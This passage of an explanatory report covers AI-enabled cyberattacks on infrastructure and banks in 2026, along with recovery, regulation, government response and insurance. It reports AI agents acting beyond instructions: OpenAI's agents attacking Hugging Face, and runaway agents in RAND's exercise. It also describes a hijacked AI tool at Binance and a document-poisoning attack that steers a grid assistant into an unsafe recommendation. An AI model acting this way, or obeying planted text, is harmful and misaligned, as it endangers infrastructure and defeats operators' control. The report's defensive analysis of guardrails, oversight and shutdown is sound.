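| Microsoft | Email and online meetings failed for about a day | A hidden software bug that left most gateway servers unresponsive |
| Federal Aviation Administration | Airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights in a day | Prime suspect: a router that a contractor had installed |
| JPMorgan Chase | Transactions slowed down | A software bug in the bank's own hardware |
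| Apple | Users lost access to iCloud and the App Store | A software update |
| National Security Agency | An internal classified network ran poorly | Scheduled routine maintenance |
| National Weather Service | The website was down for about an hour | Network maintenance |

None of these causes is a rushed security patch, although Apple's update and the two maintenance operations might have included one. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, said only that she suspected patches were responsible. The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that the causes remained unclear and that the director of national intelligence saw no sign that the outages were related.

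There may not even have been an unusual number of outages. Rob Karas, an official at CISA, said his team had compared that week with the previous 52 and found outages "up a little bit", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026). If hurried patches had suddenly started breaking systems across the economy, his count should have risen more. The comparison doesn't rule out a slower increase over the whole year, since the earlier weeks also come from a period of heavy patching.

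An earlier outage is much better evidence that a hurried fix can do harm. On December 5, 2025, Cloudflare tried to protect its customers from a new flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. It sent the change to its data centres in hundreds of cities at once, and 28 percent of the applications behind its network stopped working for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that the company already released new software in stages, but not changes to settings. The company decided to require stages for both. CrowdStrike's far larger outage in 2024 also began with an update that reached every customer quickly.

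With *staged patching*, the company with 5,000 servers might update 50 on the first day, 500 on the second and the remaining 4,450 on the third. If the patch crashes machines immediately, only the first 50, or 1 percent, go down. But if attackers have a working exploit after one day, as researchers did for the PaperCut flaws, most servers will still be unpatched. A bug like Microsoft's, which stays hidden until something triggers it, could also pass every stage.

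Few flaws justify skipping the stages. The security company VulnCheck, cited in Business Times, counted 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, of which attackers were known to have used 1,363, or about one in 73. An operator that rushed every patch would risk an outage 73 times for each flaw that attackers are known to exploit. A particular operator may face a higher proportion, because some attacks go unnoticed and attackers prefer flaws in widely used products. The ratio still supports patching internet-facing systems and flaws that attackers are known to exploit within hours, and testing the other patches first. Buch recommends a similar order for banks, starting with equipment at the edge of the network and patching internal systems later.

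### Detecting and isolating an intruder

Early detection gives an intruder less time to explore, and current AI agents leave traces that make detection easier. But Binance's security software missed the malware from the fake interview because the malware was new. Binance lost $6.3 billion in the October theft, even though it said it had stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. If no other attack succeeded, it stopped about 98 percent of them.

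Employees sometimes know about an intrusion before any software detects it. Segal points out that someone who downloads malware during a job interview may hesitate to report it, because that means admitting to job-hunting on a work computer. He advises companies to promise in advance not to punish anyone for such a report. The promise costs no money, and in a case like Binance's it could have given the security team weeks of warning.

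Once an operator detects an intruder, it can disconnect the affected machines. This limits further damage if done quickly and to everything the intruder controls. Binance's attackers took 233 million units of the currency XRP from five wallets in four minutes, too fast for a person to react. Binance then froze withdrawals, but money was still leaving almost four hours after the first theft, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026).

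The freeze failed because the attackers had given their own program permission to spend from one of the wallets. That permission was recorded on the Ethereum blockchain, outside Binance's systems, so stopping the withdrawal system did not cancel it. Binance also divides control of its keys among several parties, and no single key could revoke the permission, as Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026) explains. Dividing the keys protects against a thief who steals one of them, but here it slowed down the defenders. An operator that requires several people to approve important actions also needs a way to reach all of them within minutes.

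Binance and its partners froze or blocked about $2.85 billion, or 45 percent of the total. A power company has no comparable way to undo a blackout, so it depends more on isolating the intruder in time. Isolation can also interrupt service, because a pump disconnected from the network no longer receives commands from the control room and somebody has to operate it on site.

### Running by hand

Working manually while the computers are down shortens the interruption. This worked for the Ukrainian power companies in 2015 and for Maersk during NotPetya because they had enough people who still knew how to do the work by hand.

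Organisations lose the ability to work manually as they automate. A company that has halved its field staff can't visit every site at once, and new employees may never have opened a valve by hand. Manual work is also expensive and hard to sustain, as FedEx found after NotPetya.

Workers also need to know what the equipment is actually doing. In Claroty's demonstration, a worker who trusted the false temperatures on the controller would have let the food spoil. A thermometer not connected to the controller would have shown the true temperature. Operators can find out where such independent checks are missing by running one site by hand for a day, which is less disruptive than finding out in an emergency.

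### Rebuilding from bare metal

If intruders could have changed any part of a network, cleaning machines one at a time is risky, because a single missed copy of their software can let them back in. *Bare-metal recovery* means rebuilding from empty machines and trusted copies that the intruders could not reach. Staff create a new network with no connection to the old one. They usually start with the system that checks passwords, because most other systems rely on it. Then they install the suppliers' original versions of programs, restore the data, and check each server before connecting it.

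At 200 servers a day, the company in the example needs 25 days to rebuild all 5,000. If only 400 of them support its essential service, it can restore that service in two days by rebuilding those first. Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers in ten days instead of the usual six months, which gives an idea of realistic speeds.

| Speed | All 5,000 servers | The 400 essential servers |
|---|---|---|
| 22 a day (Maersk's normal pace) | 225 days | 18 days |
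| 200 a day | 25 days | 2 days |
| 400 a day (Maersk in 2017) | 12.5 days | 1 day |

Choosing the essential servers in advance therefore saves more time than doubling the speed of the work. But the two-day estimate is correct only if those 400 servers can run without the others. If they need another 600, for example to look up customers' accounts, restoring the service takes five days. The company can check this beforehand by starting the 400 on their own in a test.

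The estimate also leaves out the time staff need to find a backup they can trust. An intruder who got in during June and struck at the end of October could have tampered with every backup made in between. Restoring everything from May would remove the intruder's software but lose almost five months of records. Keeping data separate from programs is safer, because staff can then reinstall the programs from scratch and compare recent data with records held elsewhere, such as a customer's or another bank's. If this work takes a week, the essential service returns after nine days rather than two.

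News reports on British banks use "bare metal" differently, to mean a standby system that is independent of the bank's main technology and takes over when it fails. Monzo Stand-in is a small example. A standby can start much sooner than a rebuilt system, but the bank has to maintain it all year. It also needs up-to-date balances from the main system, so it may copy false records the attackers have created, and the bank still needs clean copies of its data.

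### What bank supervisors ask for

Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, sent her letter on July 7, 2026, to the 110 banks that the ECB supervises directly, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΚΤ καλεί τις τράπεζες να ενισχύσουν την κυβερνοανθεκτικότητά τους* (2026). The banks had until October 31 to submit a plan with responsibilities, resources and deadlines. The urgent measures were faster patching, better monitoring, and checks on suppliers. Longer-term measures included segmentation, replacing old technology, and regular tests of backups and recovery.

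To free up staff for this work, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on IT risk from September to February. It planned no penalties for banks that fell short, but said it would discuss each plan with the bank and compare the plans across the industry. The letter sets no limit on how long a bank may take to restore its services, so a bank could submit a plan that covers every heading and still need 25 days to rebuild.

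*ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's latest review, in November, found cyber and IT weaknesses at 92 percent of lenders, and that nearly three quarters received poor scores. These banks are large and closely supervised, so the results are a bad sign for organisations with less money.

The Bank of England is encouraging banks to prepare rather than setting deadlines. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor, said in October that banks could no longer assume attackers "won't get through" and needed bare-metal options for core services across the whole financial system (Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (2026)). British supervisors have urged the largest banks to examine such plans but intend to work with the industry rather than introduce new rules. This lets banks choose solutions that suit their systems,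 but a standby system is expensive, and a bank that decides for itself will probably build less than the public needs.

American regulators have concentrated on the banks' own AI. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve and two other agencies have asked banks what limits they place on AI agents, who monitors and approves the agents' actions, whether the bank can audit the agents' decisions, and how it would shut the agents down. The agencies were still gathering information and had not told banks what to do.

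### Guardrails on an organisation's own agents

The Binance theft shows why the regulators ask. Segal considers the hijacking of the company's AI tool the new element in the attack. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, but it hasn't explained which of the tool's functions the attackers abused, so other companies can't yet check whether their own tools have the same weakness.

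Thapa and colleagues use the term "bounded deployment" for an AI system whose owner limits its authority, its connections and the damage it can do. Narrow permissions provide most of the protection, because someone who hijacks an agent can do only what the agent was allowed to do. An agent that looks for suspicious logins needs to read records, but it doesn't need to install software or create accounts. Permissions tend to grow because an agent that can do more is more useful, so someone has to review them regularly.

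A person should also approve any irreversible action, such as sending a large payment, deleting backups or disconnecting a substation. Approval works only if there are few requests. If an agent sends 500 requests a day and each takes a minute to check, one person will spend more than eight hours checking them and will soon start approving them without reading.

Human approval can fail even when the reviewer pays attention. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid operator whose AI assistant reads technical manuals and incident reports. An attacker tampers with one of these documents, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching operation that seems to follow the usual procedure. An engineer under time pressure accepts it. To catch the mistake, the engineer would need information from somewhere the assistant doesn't control, such as a separate display of the grid's condition.

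Logs let investigators reconstruct what an agent did, if the agent can't alter them. Karas described a CISA test in which AI gained control of a web application, and three testers with about 20 years' experience each could not work out how. Complete logs can also be too long to read. A person would need about 49 hours to review the 17,600 or so actions in the attack on Hugging Face at ten seconds each. An operator therefore needs software that picks out the important entries while the agent is still running.

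Finally, an operator needs a tested way to stop its agents. Closing the program may not be enough, because the agent may have started other programs or granted permissions that remain in force, like the one that allowed the draining of Binance's wallet to continue. A proper test interrupts an agent during a realistic task, cancels its credentials and checks that none of its activity continues. It also shows whether staff can do the work without the agent, which is especially important if the agent is part of the organisation's defences. Khaleej Times reports that supervisors are asking euro area banks to ensure they can shut down and restart systems in a controlled way. It also reports that some firms still have significant gaps.

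### Practising for the loss of several suppliers

Exercises test these measures together and show where they conflict. Buch suggests that banks rehearse responding to very fast attacks, flaws that affect many systems at once, data destruction, and the loss of a cloud service or other supplier. Most organisations find it easier to imagine losing one supplier than several.

The November outages suggest a realistic scenario. Microsoft's email and meetings failed first, which also broke connections to OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI services. Workday, which more than 11,500 organisations use for staff records and pay, went down the next evening. JPMorgan's transactions slowed the following Monday. A company that relied on all of them would have had trouble with communication, payroll and payments within five days, even though no attacker was involved.

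In a useful exercise, the organisers remove such services one at a time without announcing which is next. Participants may find that the emergency phone list is in the email system, or that the backup supplier's contract requires a login through the supplier that has failed. Cloudflare found such dependencies in its own emergency procedures and decided to remove them. The exercise should continue until the organisation has restored a real service from its backups, because discussion alone can't show whether the backups work. Even then, it tests only failures that the organisers have thought of.

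### Who can't afford this?

Unlike a large bank, a small utility can't do all of this. Keeping someone on watch over a network around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs before holidays and illness. At the water utility that John Watters described, the only IT worker also has to install the patches, keep the backups and fix the email.

Some organisations lack basic protections even when they have a strong reason to invest in them. In 2025, the security company CyberSheath surveyed 300 US defence contractors that would soon need a security certificate for military contracts. Only 29 percent had secure backups and 27 percent required a second proof of identity at login, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. CyberSheath sells help with such requirements. The survey didn't include utilities or hospitals, but those often have less money and no such contracts to lose.

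Some outside help has also become scarcer. CISA had lost staff and money by October 2025, and a centre through which American state and local bodies share warnings about attacks had lost its federal funding.

A water company with little money should probably start by disconnecting its controllers from the internet, keeping a copy of their settings offline, and making sure workers can run the pumps by hand. These steps don't require specialists on duty at night, and they help against accidents as well as attacks. A hospital has fewer cheap options. It can print medication lists and practise with paper records, but staff can't do the work of a scanner or a laboratory system by hand. To limit the damage further, a small hospital would need spare equipment, a neighbouring hospital that can take its patients, or a shared team that can rebuild its systems quickly, and it can't pay for much of that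 alone.

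## How would governments respond, and who would pay?

A small hospital or water company that can't recover alone will look to the government for help. In the United States, the 2016 National Cyber Incident Response Plan sets out which agencies would provide it. CISA released a draft update for public comment in December 2024. In November 2026, ot.gr, a Greek news site summarising a Newsweek article, still described the update as a draft. The 2016 plan therefore still stands, but the draft is a better guide to how the agencies now expect to work.

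### The American plan

The government rates cyber incidents on a scale from 0 to 5. The definitions below follow the wording of CISA's notification guidelines, and the last column is based on CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024).

| Level | Definition | Response under the draft plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0, White | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential | Outside the plan |
| 1, Green | Unlikely to affect public health or safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations, civil liberties or public confidence | Outside the plan |
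| 2, Yellow | May affect one of these | Agencies may use parts of the plan |
| 3, Orange | Likely to have a demonstrable impact | A "significant cyber incident", for which agencies normally use the whole plan |
| 4, Red | Likely to have a significant impact | Same as level 3 |
| 5, Black | Imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure services, the stability of the national government, or American lives | Same as level 3 |

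The response is the same from level 3 upwards, so it would matter little if officials disagreed about whether an impact is "demonstrable" or "significant". But the draft has no extra measures for a Black event, which could overwhelm the agencies themselves.

The draft divides the work as follows:

- CISA helps victims protect and repair their systems.
- The Justice Department and the FBI investigate the attackers and try to stop them.
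- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence.
- A specialised agency for each sector, such as the Department of Energy for electricity, contributes its expertise.
- A private company runs its own recovery, and the federal government usually plays no part in that.

Two groups coordinate the agencies. The Cyber Response Group, led from the White House, handles policy and decides by consensus how severe an incident is. If its members disagree, the National Security Council decides. A Cyber Unified Coordination Group runs the joint response to a particular incident. The government must form one when a significant incident hits a company whose failure could, in the Secretary of Homeland Security's judgement, have catastrophic regional or national effects.

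If the Secretary finds that other resources are probably insufficient, a formal declaration opens a special response fund for 120 days at a time. Congress gave this fund $100 million over five years, a thousandth of the damage in GovAI's larger blackout scenario. The fund could pay for experts and replacement equipment, but not for the losses.

The plan also covers only the computers. In a blackout, emergency managers would handle water, shelter and transport through a separate body with almost the same name, the Unified Coordination Group. Both groups would need the Department of Energy's specialists at the same time.

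### What if the phones don't work?

Suppose an attack cuts off electricity in several states and takes down phones and the internet. Under the draft, companies tell CISA what they are seeing, agencies agree on the severity, CISA publishes advice for other operators, and officials coordinate what they tell the public. Each step requires people to reach one another. The draft tells agencies to have facilities and communications ready for a major incident, but leaves the details to each agency's internal procedures. Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, asked in the Newsweek article how people would make calls with no service at all.

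Andrew Faulhaber proposes a partial answer in *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute. He wants a physical operations centre where CISA, the Department of Energy, the FBI, the military, intelligence agencies and state and local officials would work side by side. He notes that CISA is the national coordinator but has no clear power to direct other agencies in a crisis, and he would give the lead agency more authority.

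A shared room would help officials agree with one another, but it would do less for an engineer at a distant substation who still couldn't receive their decisions. Private companies own most American infrastructure, and with some exceptions they don't have to cooperate with the government. Operators who already know how to act without instructions, including how to restore power by hand as engineers did in Ukraine, may therefore be more useful than a better command centre.

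In May 2026 CISA launched CI Fortify, a programme that advises critical infrastructure operators to prepare to disconnect their industrial equipment from suppliers, telecommunications and office networks, and to keep supplying their most important customers while disconnected (Collins (2026), in *CISA Launches CI Fortify Initiative to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). CISA also tells operators to plan for losing the internet, phones, cloud services and suppliers. CISA and its partners published guidance on isolation in July and were still preparing guidance on recovery in September, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*. Matthew Rogers, a CISA specialist in industrial systems, warned that short tests of separate parts can mislead, and that operators know a plan works only after trying it on the whole system.

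A power company that disconnects itself is harder to attack, but it can't easily report what it sees or coordinate with neighbouring companies as they restart the grid. It needs a separate way to talk to them, such as radio or satellite phones. CISA's strategy of October 2026 includes plans to extend priority telephone services over mobile networks and commercial satellites, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense*. These plans run to 2030, so they would not help much in an attack next spring.

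CISA's own preparation has been uneven, including for problems much easier than a blackout. In May 2026, a contractor exposed some of the agency's passwords and cloud keys on a public website, and a journalist had to alert the agency. The Next Web's *The US agency that defends federal networks* reports that CISA had no plan for such an incident, so its staff wrote one while dealing with it.

### Warnings that never arrive

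The government can also prevent some damage if it hears about an intrusion early. In the earlier example of 70 control rooms, each with a 5 percent chance of discovering the intruders, the attackers stay hidden only 3 percent of the time if every company that finds them warns the others. If only half of those companies warn the others, the attackers stay hidden 17 percent of the time (0.975^70).

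A 2022 law is meant to make such warnings compulsory. It would generally require operators of critical infrastructure to report a substantial incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. But the law needs detailed rules from CISA, and MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* reports that the final version was still under White House review on November 11, 2026, more than four years after the law passed. Companies had objected to the cost and the overlap with other reporting rules.

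The 72-hour reporting limit is short enough when an intruder prepares for months, because a report on the third day still leaves time to warn others. It is too long for an attack that lasts a few hours. It also would not help if a company mistook the intrusion for a fault, as some do in the Lloyd's scenario.

### Whom would officials blame?

In 2025, RAND ran an exercise called "Robot Insurgency" four times to test how senior officials might react to a catastrophe of this kind (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played the president's most senior security advisers with no time to prepare, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

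In the first half, a cyberattack strikes self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the country, and similar attacks occur elsewhere in the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The second half is set a week later. Investigators have established that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread worldwide and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their goals are unknown.

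The players' advice in the first half depended on whom they suspected. The last column of the table is an inference about the consequences of a mistake, not a finding of the exercise.

| Suspected attacker | What players favoured | If they are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treating the attack as an act of war and moving forces to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example near Taiwan | The United States risks a war and loses a partner it needs against terrorists or a runaway agent |
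| Terrorists | A broad international coalition, preferably including China | If China did it, the attacker joins the investigation |
| A runaway AI agent | Rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks | If China did it, the attacker learns how American networks are defended |

The players recognised that they couldn't do all of these at once, so they wanted investigators to identify the attacker quickly. That may be unrealistic. The White House did not publicly blame Russia for NotPetya until almost eight months after the attack, and OpenAI needed days to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Uncertainty also made the players more aggressive. Those who feared further attacks were more willing to take preventive steps that were themselves disruptive.

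The players suggested several measures that make sense whoever is responsible: strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that attackers might control, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they didn't know which systems to shut down first, or whether the government could shut down particular ones. Some wanted to ask civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

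The exercise has limits. Smith and colleagues count only 17 current or former government officials among the 50 players, and the rest were analysts. The fourth run was the only one in which every player was an official. RAND designed the scenario around a loss of control, so the exercise provides no evidence about how likely that is. The players also learned the attacker's identity for certain after a week, whereas real investigators may offer only a probability. Finally, the players listed tools they wanted but didn't test whether those tools would work. RAND planned further runs in which players might have some of them, such as rapid identification of the attacker.

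### Exercises in Europe and the G7

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three similar exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, an AI model whose developer has government backing, for large-scale attacks. Another company then releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer solves the problem.

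The officials had not agreed when a wave of attacks becomes a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also didn't know which essential services were most exposed, so they couldn't decide whom to help first. To judge how dangerous FlowGPT was, they had to rely on its developer, which had reason to play down the risk. Acting against the developer would also have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company.

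The American severity scale would have helped with the first problem but not the other two. Shamir and colleagues also found that specific advice for the most exposed organisations was more useful than a general warning. The same would be true in the United States, where a notice telling every company to be careful would be little use to a water utility that needs to know which controllers to disconnect.

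In October 2026, after the Financial Stability Board had warned of simultaneous failures at several firms, the G7's finance ministers approved exercises on AI-enabled attacks on banks. In *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*, Sellers (2026) writes that the planned scenarios resemble catastrophes insurers have modelled for years. Approving the exercises doesn't show how well prepared the ministers are. They would probably learn most from a scenario that past outages have not tested, in which customers' balances may be wrong and nobody knows who is responsible.

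### Help in an emergency

On August 27, 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, published OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. They warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated within months. The Israeli news site ynet noted that Meta and xAI had not signed.

The signatories want every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses first and replace old systems. They call on security companies to build AI tools that operators of essential services can use, and on governments to pay for stronger defences at hospitals, water utilities and local authorities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing, Tech Giants Warn*. They also propose that AI developers give vetted defenders access to their most capable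 models during major incidents, along with money, training and practical help.

Emergency access would fill a gap, because a water company whose controllers are under attack may need help that Anthropic's public filters block, such as a security check of an industrial controller. But an AI company can hardly vet hundreds of utilities in the middle of an attack, so it would have to approve them beforehand, as it does with staged access. The utility would also need a working internet connection and somebody who could act on the model's advice. Emergency access would therefore work best for specialist teams that serve many utilities, use their own communications, and have practised with the model.

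The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic & 100+ Tech Firms Warn Of Narrowing Window* reports that the companies' letter contains no specific commitments, deadlines or investments. Many of the signatories also sell the products they want others to buy.

Nobody has estimated the cost of helping weak operators, but a rough calculation shows why they need to share that help. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. Suppose it takes five employees, at a total cost of $750,000 a year, to keep one person on watch around the clock. Giving every system its own round-the-clock watch would cost $37.5 billion a year. One centre for every 100 systems, with three people on each shift, would cost about $1.1 billion a year in total. The centres could only raise the alarm, so somebody on site would still have to disconnect the pump.

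By early December 2026, most of these measures were still voluntary or unfinished.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| National response plan | 2016 version stands; the update is a draft |
| Compulsory reporting of incidents | Final rule under White House review in November |
| CI Fortify | Guidance on isolation published, guidance on recovery in preparation; voluntary |
| Government practices for incidents caused by AI agents | Published October 16; voluntary |
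| G7 exercises on AI attacks | Approved in October |
| Emergency access to AI models | Proposed in the open letter, without commitments |
| Permanent operations centre | Proposed by CSIS |

The fourth item, from three American agencies including CISA and the National Security Agency, covers AI agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies treat an agent hijacked by an outsider as an ordinary security incident. Responders may not know in the first hours which kind of incident they have, though the distinction is sensible for a report written afterwards. The agencies' advice includes building ways to stop agents quickly and assuming that agents will often find any gap in their restrictions.

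On December 1, speakers from OpenAI, Comcast and other organisations discussed what the next Congress should do about AI cybersecurity risks (Keith, 2026, *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards*). They urged AI developers and infrastructure operators to cooperate more closely.

### Rules between states

States already have a non-binding rule against attacking one another's essential services. In 2015, a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed that a state should not breach its obligations under international law by intentionally damaging another's critical infrastructure through computer networks. The General Assembly endorsed the group's work that December, the same month Russian hackers cut off electricity in Ukraine.

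Besides Russia's disregard for it, the rule has two weaknesses. It covers only damage, so a government can claim to comply while its hackers wait inside a foreign power company's systems, as the Volt Typhoon group has done in American networks. It also covers only intentional acts, so a military AI agent that spread into a hospital by mistake would do the same harm as a deliberate attack without clearly breaking the rule.

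Another rule could require a government to warn others as soon as it loses control of an agent. The players in RAND's exercise wanted something similar, a private channel to China for discussing runaway agents, set up before a crisis. Such a channel would be cheap and would not require either side to reveal its weapons. But a warning would be believable only if the government had given honest ones before, perhaps about smaller accidents. A government would also have little to report if companies in its country didn't tell it about their accidents.

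### Who bears the loss?

Insurance can spread the cost of ordinary cyberattacks, but it is much less suitable for a catastrophe because of *accumulation risk*, an insurer's exposure to one event that produces claims from many customers at once.

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million a year, and claims exceed $130 million less than once in 400 years. It can charge $150 million a year in premiums and be fairly safe. Now suppose 3,000 of the customers use the same cloud company, and once in a century a failure there gives all of them a claim. This adds only $30 million to the average yearly cost, which the premiums still cover. But when the failure happens, the insurer owes $3 billion at once. With $50 million left over each year after ordinary claims, it would need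 60 years to save that much.

Insurers usually deal with large losses through *reinsurance*, which is insurance they buy from other insurers. It works well for hurricanes and earthquakes, because a storm in Florida doesn't cause an earthquake in Japan, and a reinsurer that covers both is unlikely to pay for both in the same year. A flaw in widely used software can affect Florida and Japan on the same day, so spreading the risk around the world helps much less.

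The reinsurer Swiss Re and the London School of Economics argued in September 2026 that the private sector cannot bear the losses from an extreme cyber event that hits many policyholders at once (summarised in Hinton, 2026, *Swiss Re*). They cited the economy's dependence on a few cloud and payment companies, three of which process 97 percent of the world's credit card transactions. Swiss Re wants to combine public money, reinsurance and *insurance-linked securities*, which are investments that pay interest but lose value if a particular disaster happens.

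Swiss Re has an interest in this conclusion, because a reinsurer gains if taxpayers take over the largest losses. The report also describes these risks as too large for private capital "by definition", which leaves open how large an event has to be. Private insurers may be able to cover a $10 billion event but not a $1 trillion one. The basic argument is still sound, since an insurer can't promise to pay more than it can raise. Insurance-linked securities would bring in new money, but investors may demand high returns if a cyber catastrophe is likely to reduce the value of their other investments too.

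The report also compares what 91 large American companies told their investors in 2019 and 2026. The share that named cyberattacks as a risk rose from 91 to 98 percent, but the share that mentioned failures of critical infrastructure fell from 53 to 48 percent. Companies may therefore be focusing more on attacks on themselves than on attacks on the services they depend on.

### What the policies leave out

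Insurers also limit accumulation by excluding the largest events from their policies, commonly through an exclusion for war. After NotPetya, Merck's insurers refused to pay some of its claims, arguing that the Russian attack was a hostile or warlike act. A New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023, because the exclusion did not cover an attack that hit an accounting program's customers and was not part of any military action. Lloyd's of London had already told its insurers to write clearer terms, and since March 2023 their standalone cyber policies have had to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function.

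Who pays can therefore depend on who attacked, just as the players' advice did in RAND's exercise. If a criminal gang disables a group of hospitals, the hospitals may have valid claims, but they may not if a government does the same damage as part of an attack that paralyses the country. The outcome is much less clear if a government's own agent attacks them by mistake, and the hospitals might have to rebuild before anyone settled the question.

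Cyber policies also commonly exclude losses from failures of electricity, telecommunications or the internet outside the customer's control. A shop whose policy has this exclusion may be insured for sales it loses when hackers break into its computers, but not for the same loss when they black out the whole city. In a large blackout, businesses and households would bear most of the loss themselves unless the government compensated them.

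### Should the government share the cost?

With a *public backstop*, the government agrees in advance to pay part of the losses above a certain level. The United States has one for terrorism, under the law that also produced the Atlanta bomb exercise. Each insurer first pays losses equal to a fifth of its relevant premiums, and the government then pays 80 percent of the rest, up to a limit of $100 billion for the whole programme. The law can cover some cyber policies, but only if the government certifies the attack as terrorism. Accidents and attacks by gangs that only wanted money would not qualify.

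A government can borrow after a disaster and repay the debt over decades, which an insurer facing bankruptcy cannot do. It would also face pressure to help even if it had promised nothing, and rules written beforehand are likely to be fairer than payments negotiated during a blackout. Insurers might also sell more cover for ordinary attacks if they knew their maximum loss.

The main objection is that people protect themselves less when somebody else pays. Suppose a company has a 3 percent chance each year of losing $100 million, and can halve that chance by spending $1 million a year on security. The security saves $1.5 million a year on average, so it is worth buying. If the government pays 80 percent of the loss, the company saves only $300,000 a year, which is less than the security costs, so it has no financial reason to buy it.

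The objection is weaker for a company that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe anyway. If its owners have only $20 million to lose, the same measure saves them just $300,000 a year even without a backstop. A backstop that starts at very large losses would therefore weaken incentives less than one that also covers ordinary attacks, which most companies can survive and should pay to prevent.

Several conditions could restore much of the incentive:

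- **Basic security first.** The government pays only for companies that meet a standard, such as tested offline backups and no industrial controllers open to the internet. In the example, the company's average yearly cost would be $1.3 million with the security measure and $3 million without it, so it would buy the measure.
- **A share of every loss.** Companies and insurers keep paying part of the cost, so they still gain from preventing it.
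- **A charge for shared suppliers.** Suppliers on which many others depend pay more into the scheme, and less if their customers can switch quickly.
- **A trigger based on damage.** Payments start when total losses pass a set amount, whoever caused them, so victims don't have to wait for investigators.

The first condition is the hardest to enforce, because a company can pass an inspection in January and reconnect a controller in March. A damage trigger would also leave taxpayers covering acts of war that private insurers exclude.

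A backstop for insurers would also fail to help most of the people affected. If a blackout did $100 billion of damage and insurance covered a tenth of it, the victims would still bear $90 billion of the loss even if the government paid every insured claim. To compensate them, the government would need a separate fund, or would have to require insurers to cover infrastructure failures and then share that cost too.

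The security standard could exclude the operators that need help most. A water company with one IT worker might fail it and lose its right to compensation, even though its customers had no say in its spending. The government would have to pay for the company's backups and help it disconnect its controllers before making either a condition of cover.
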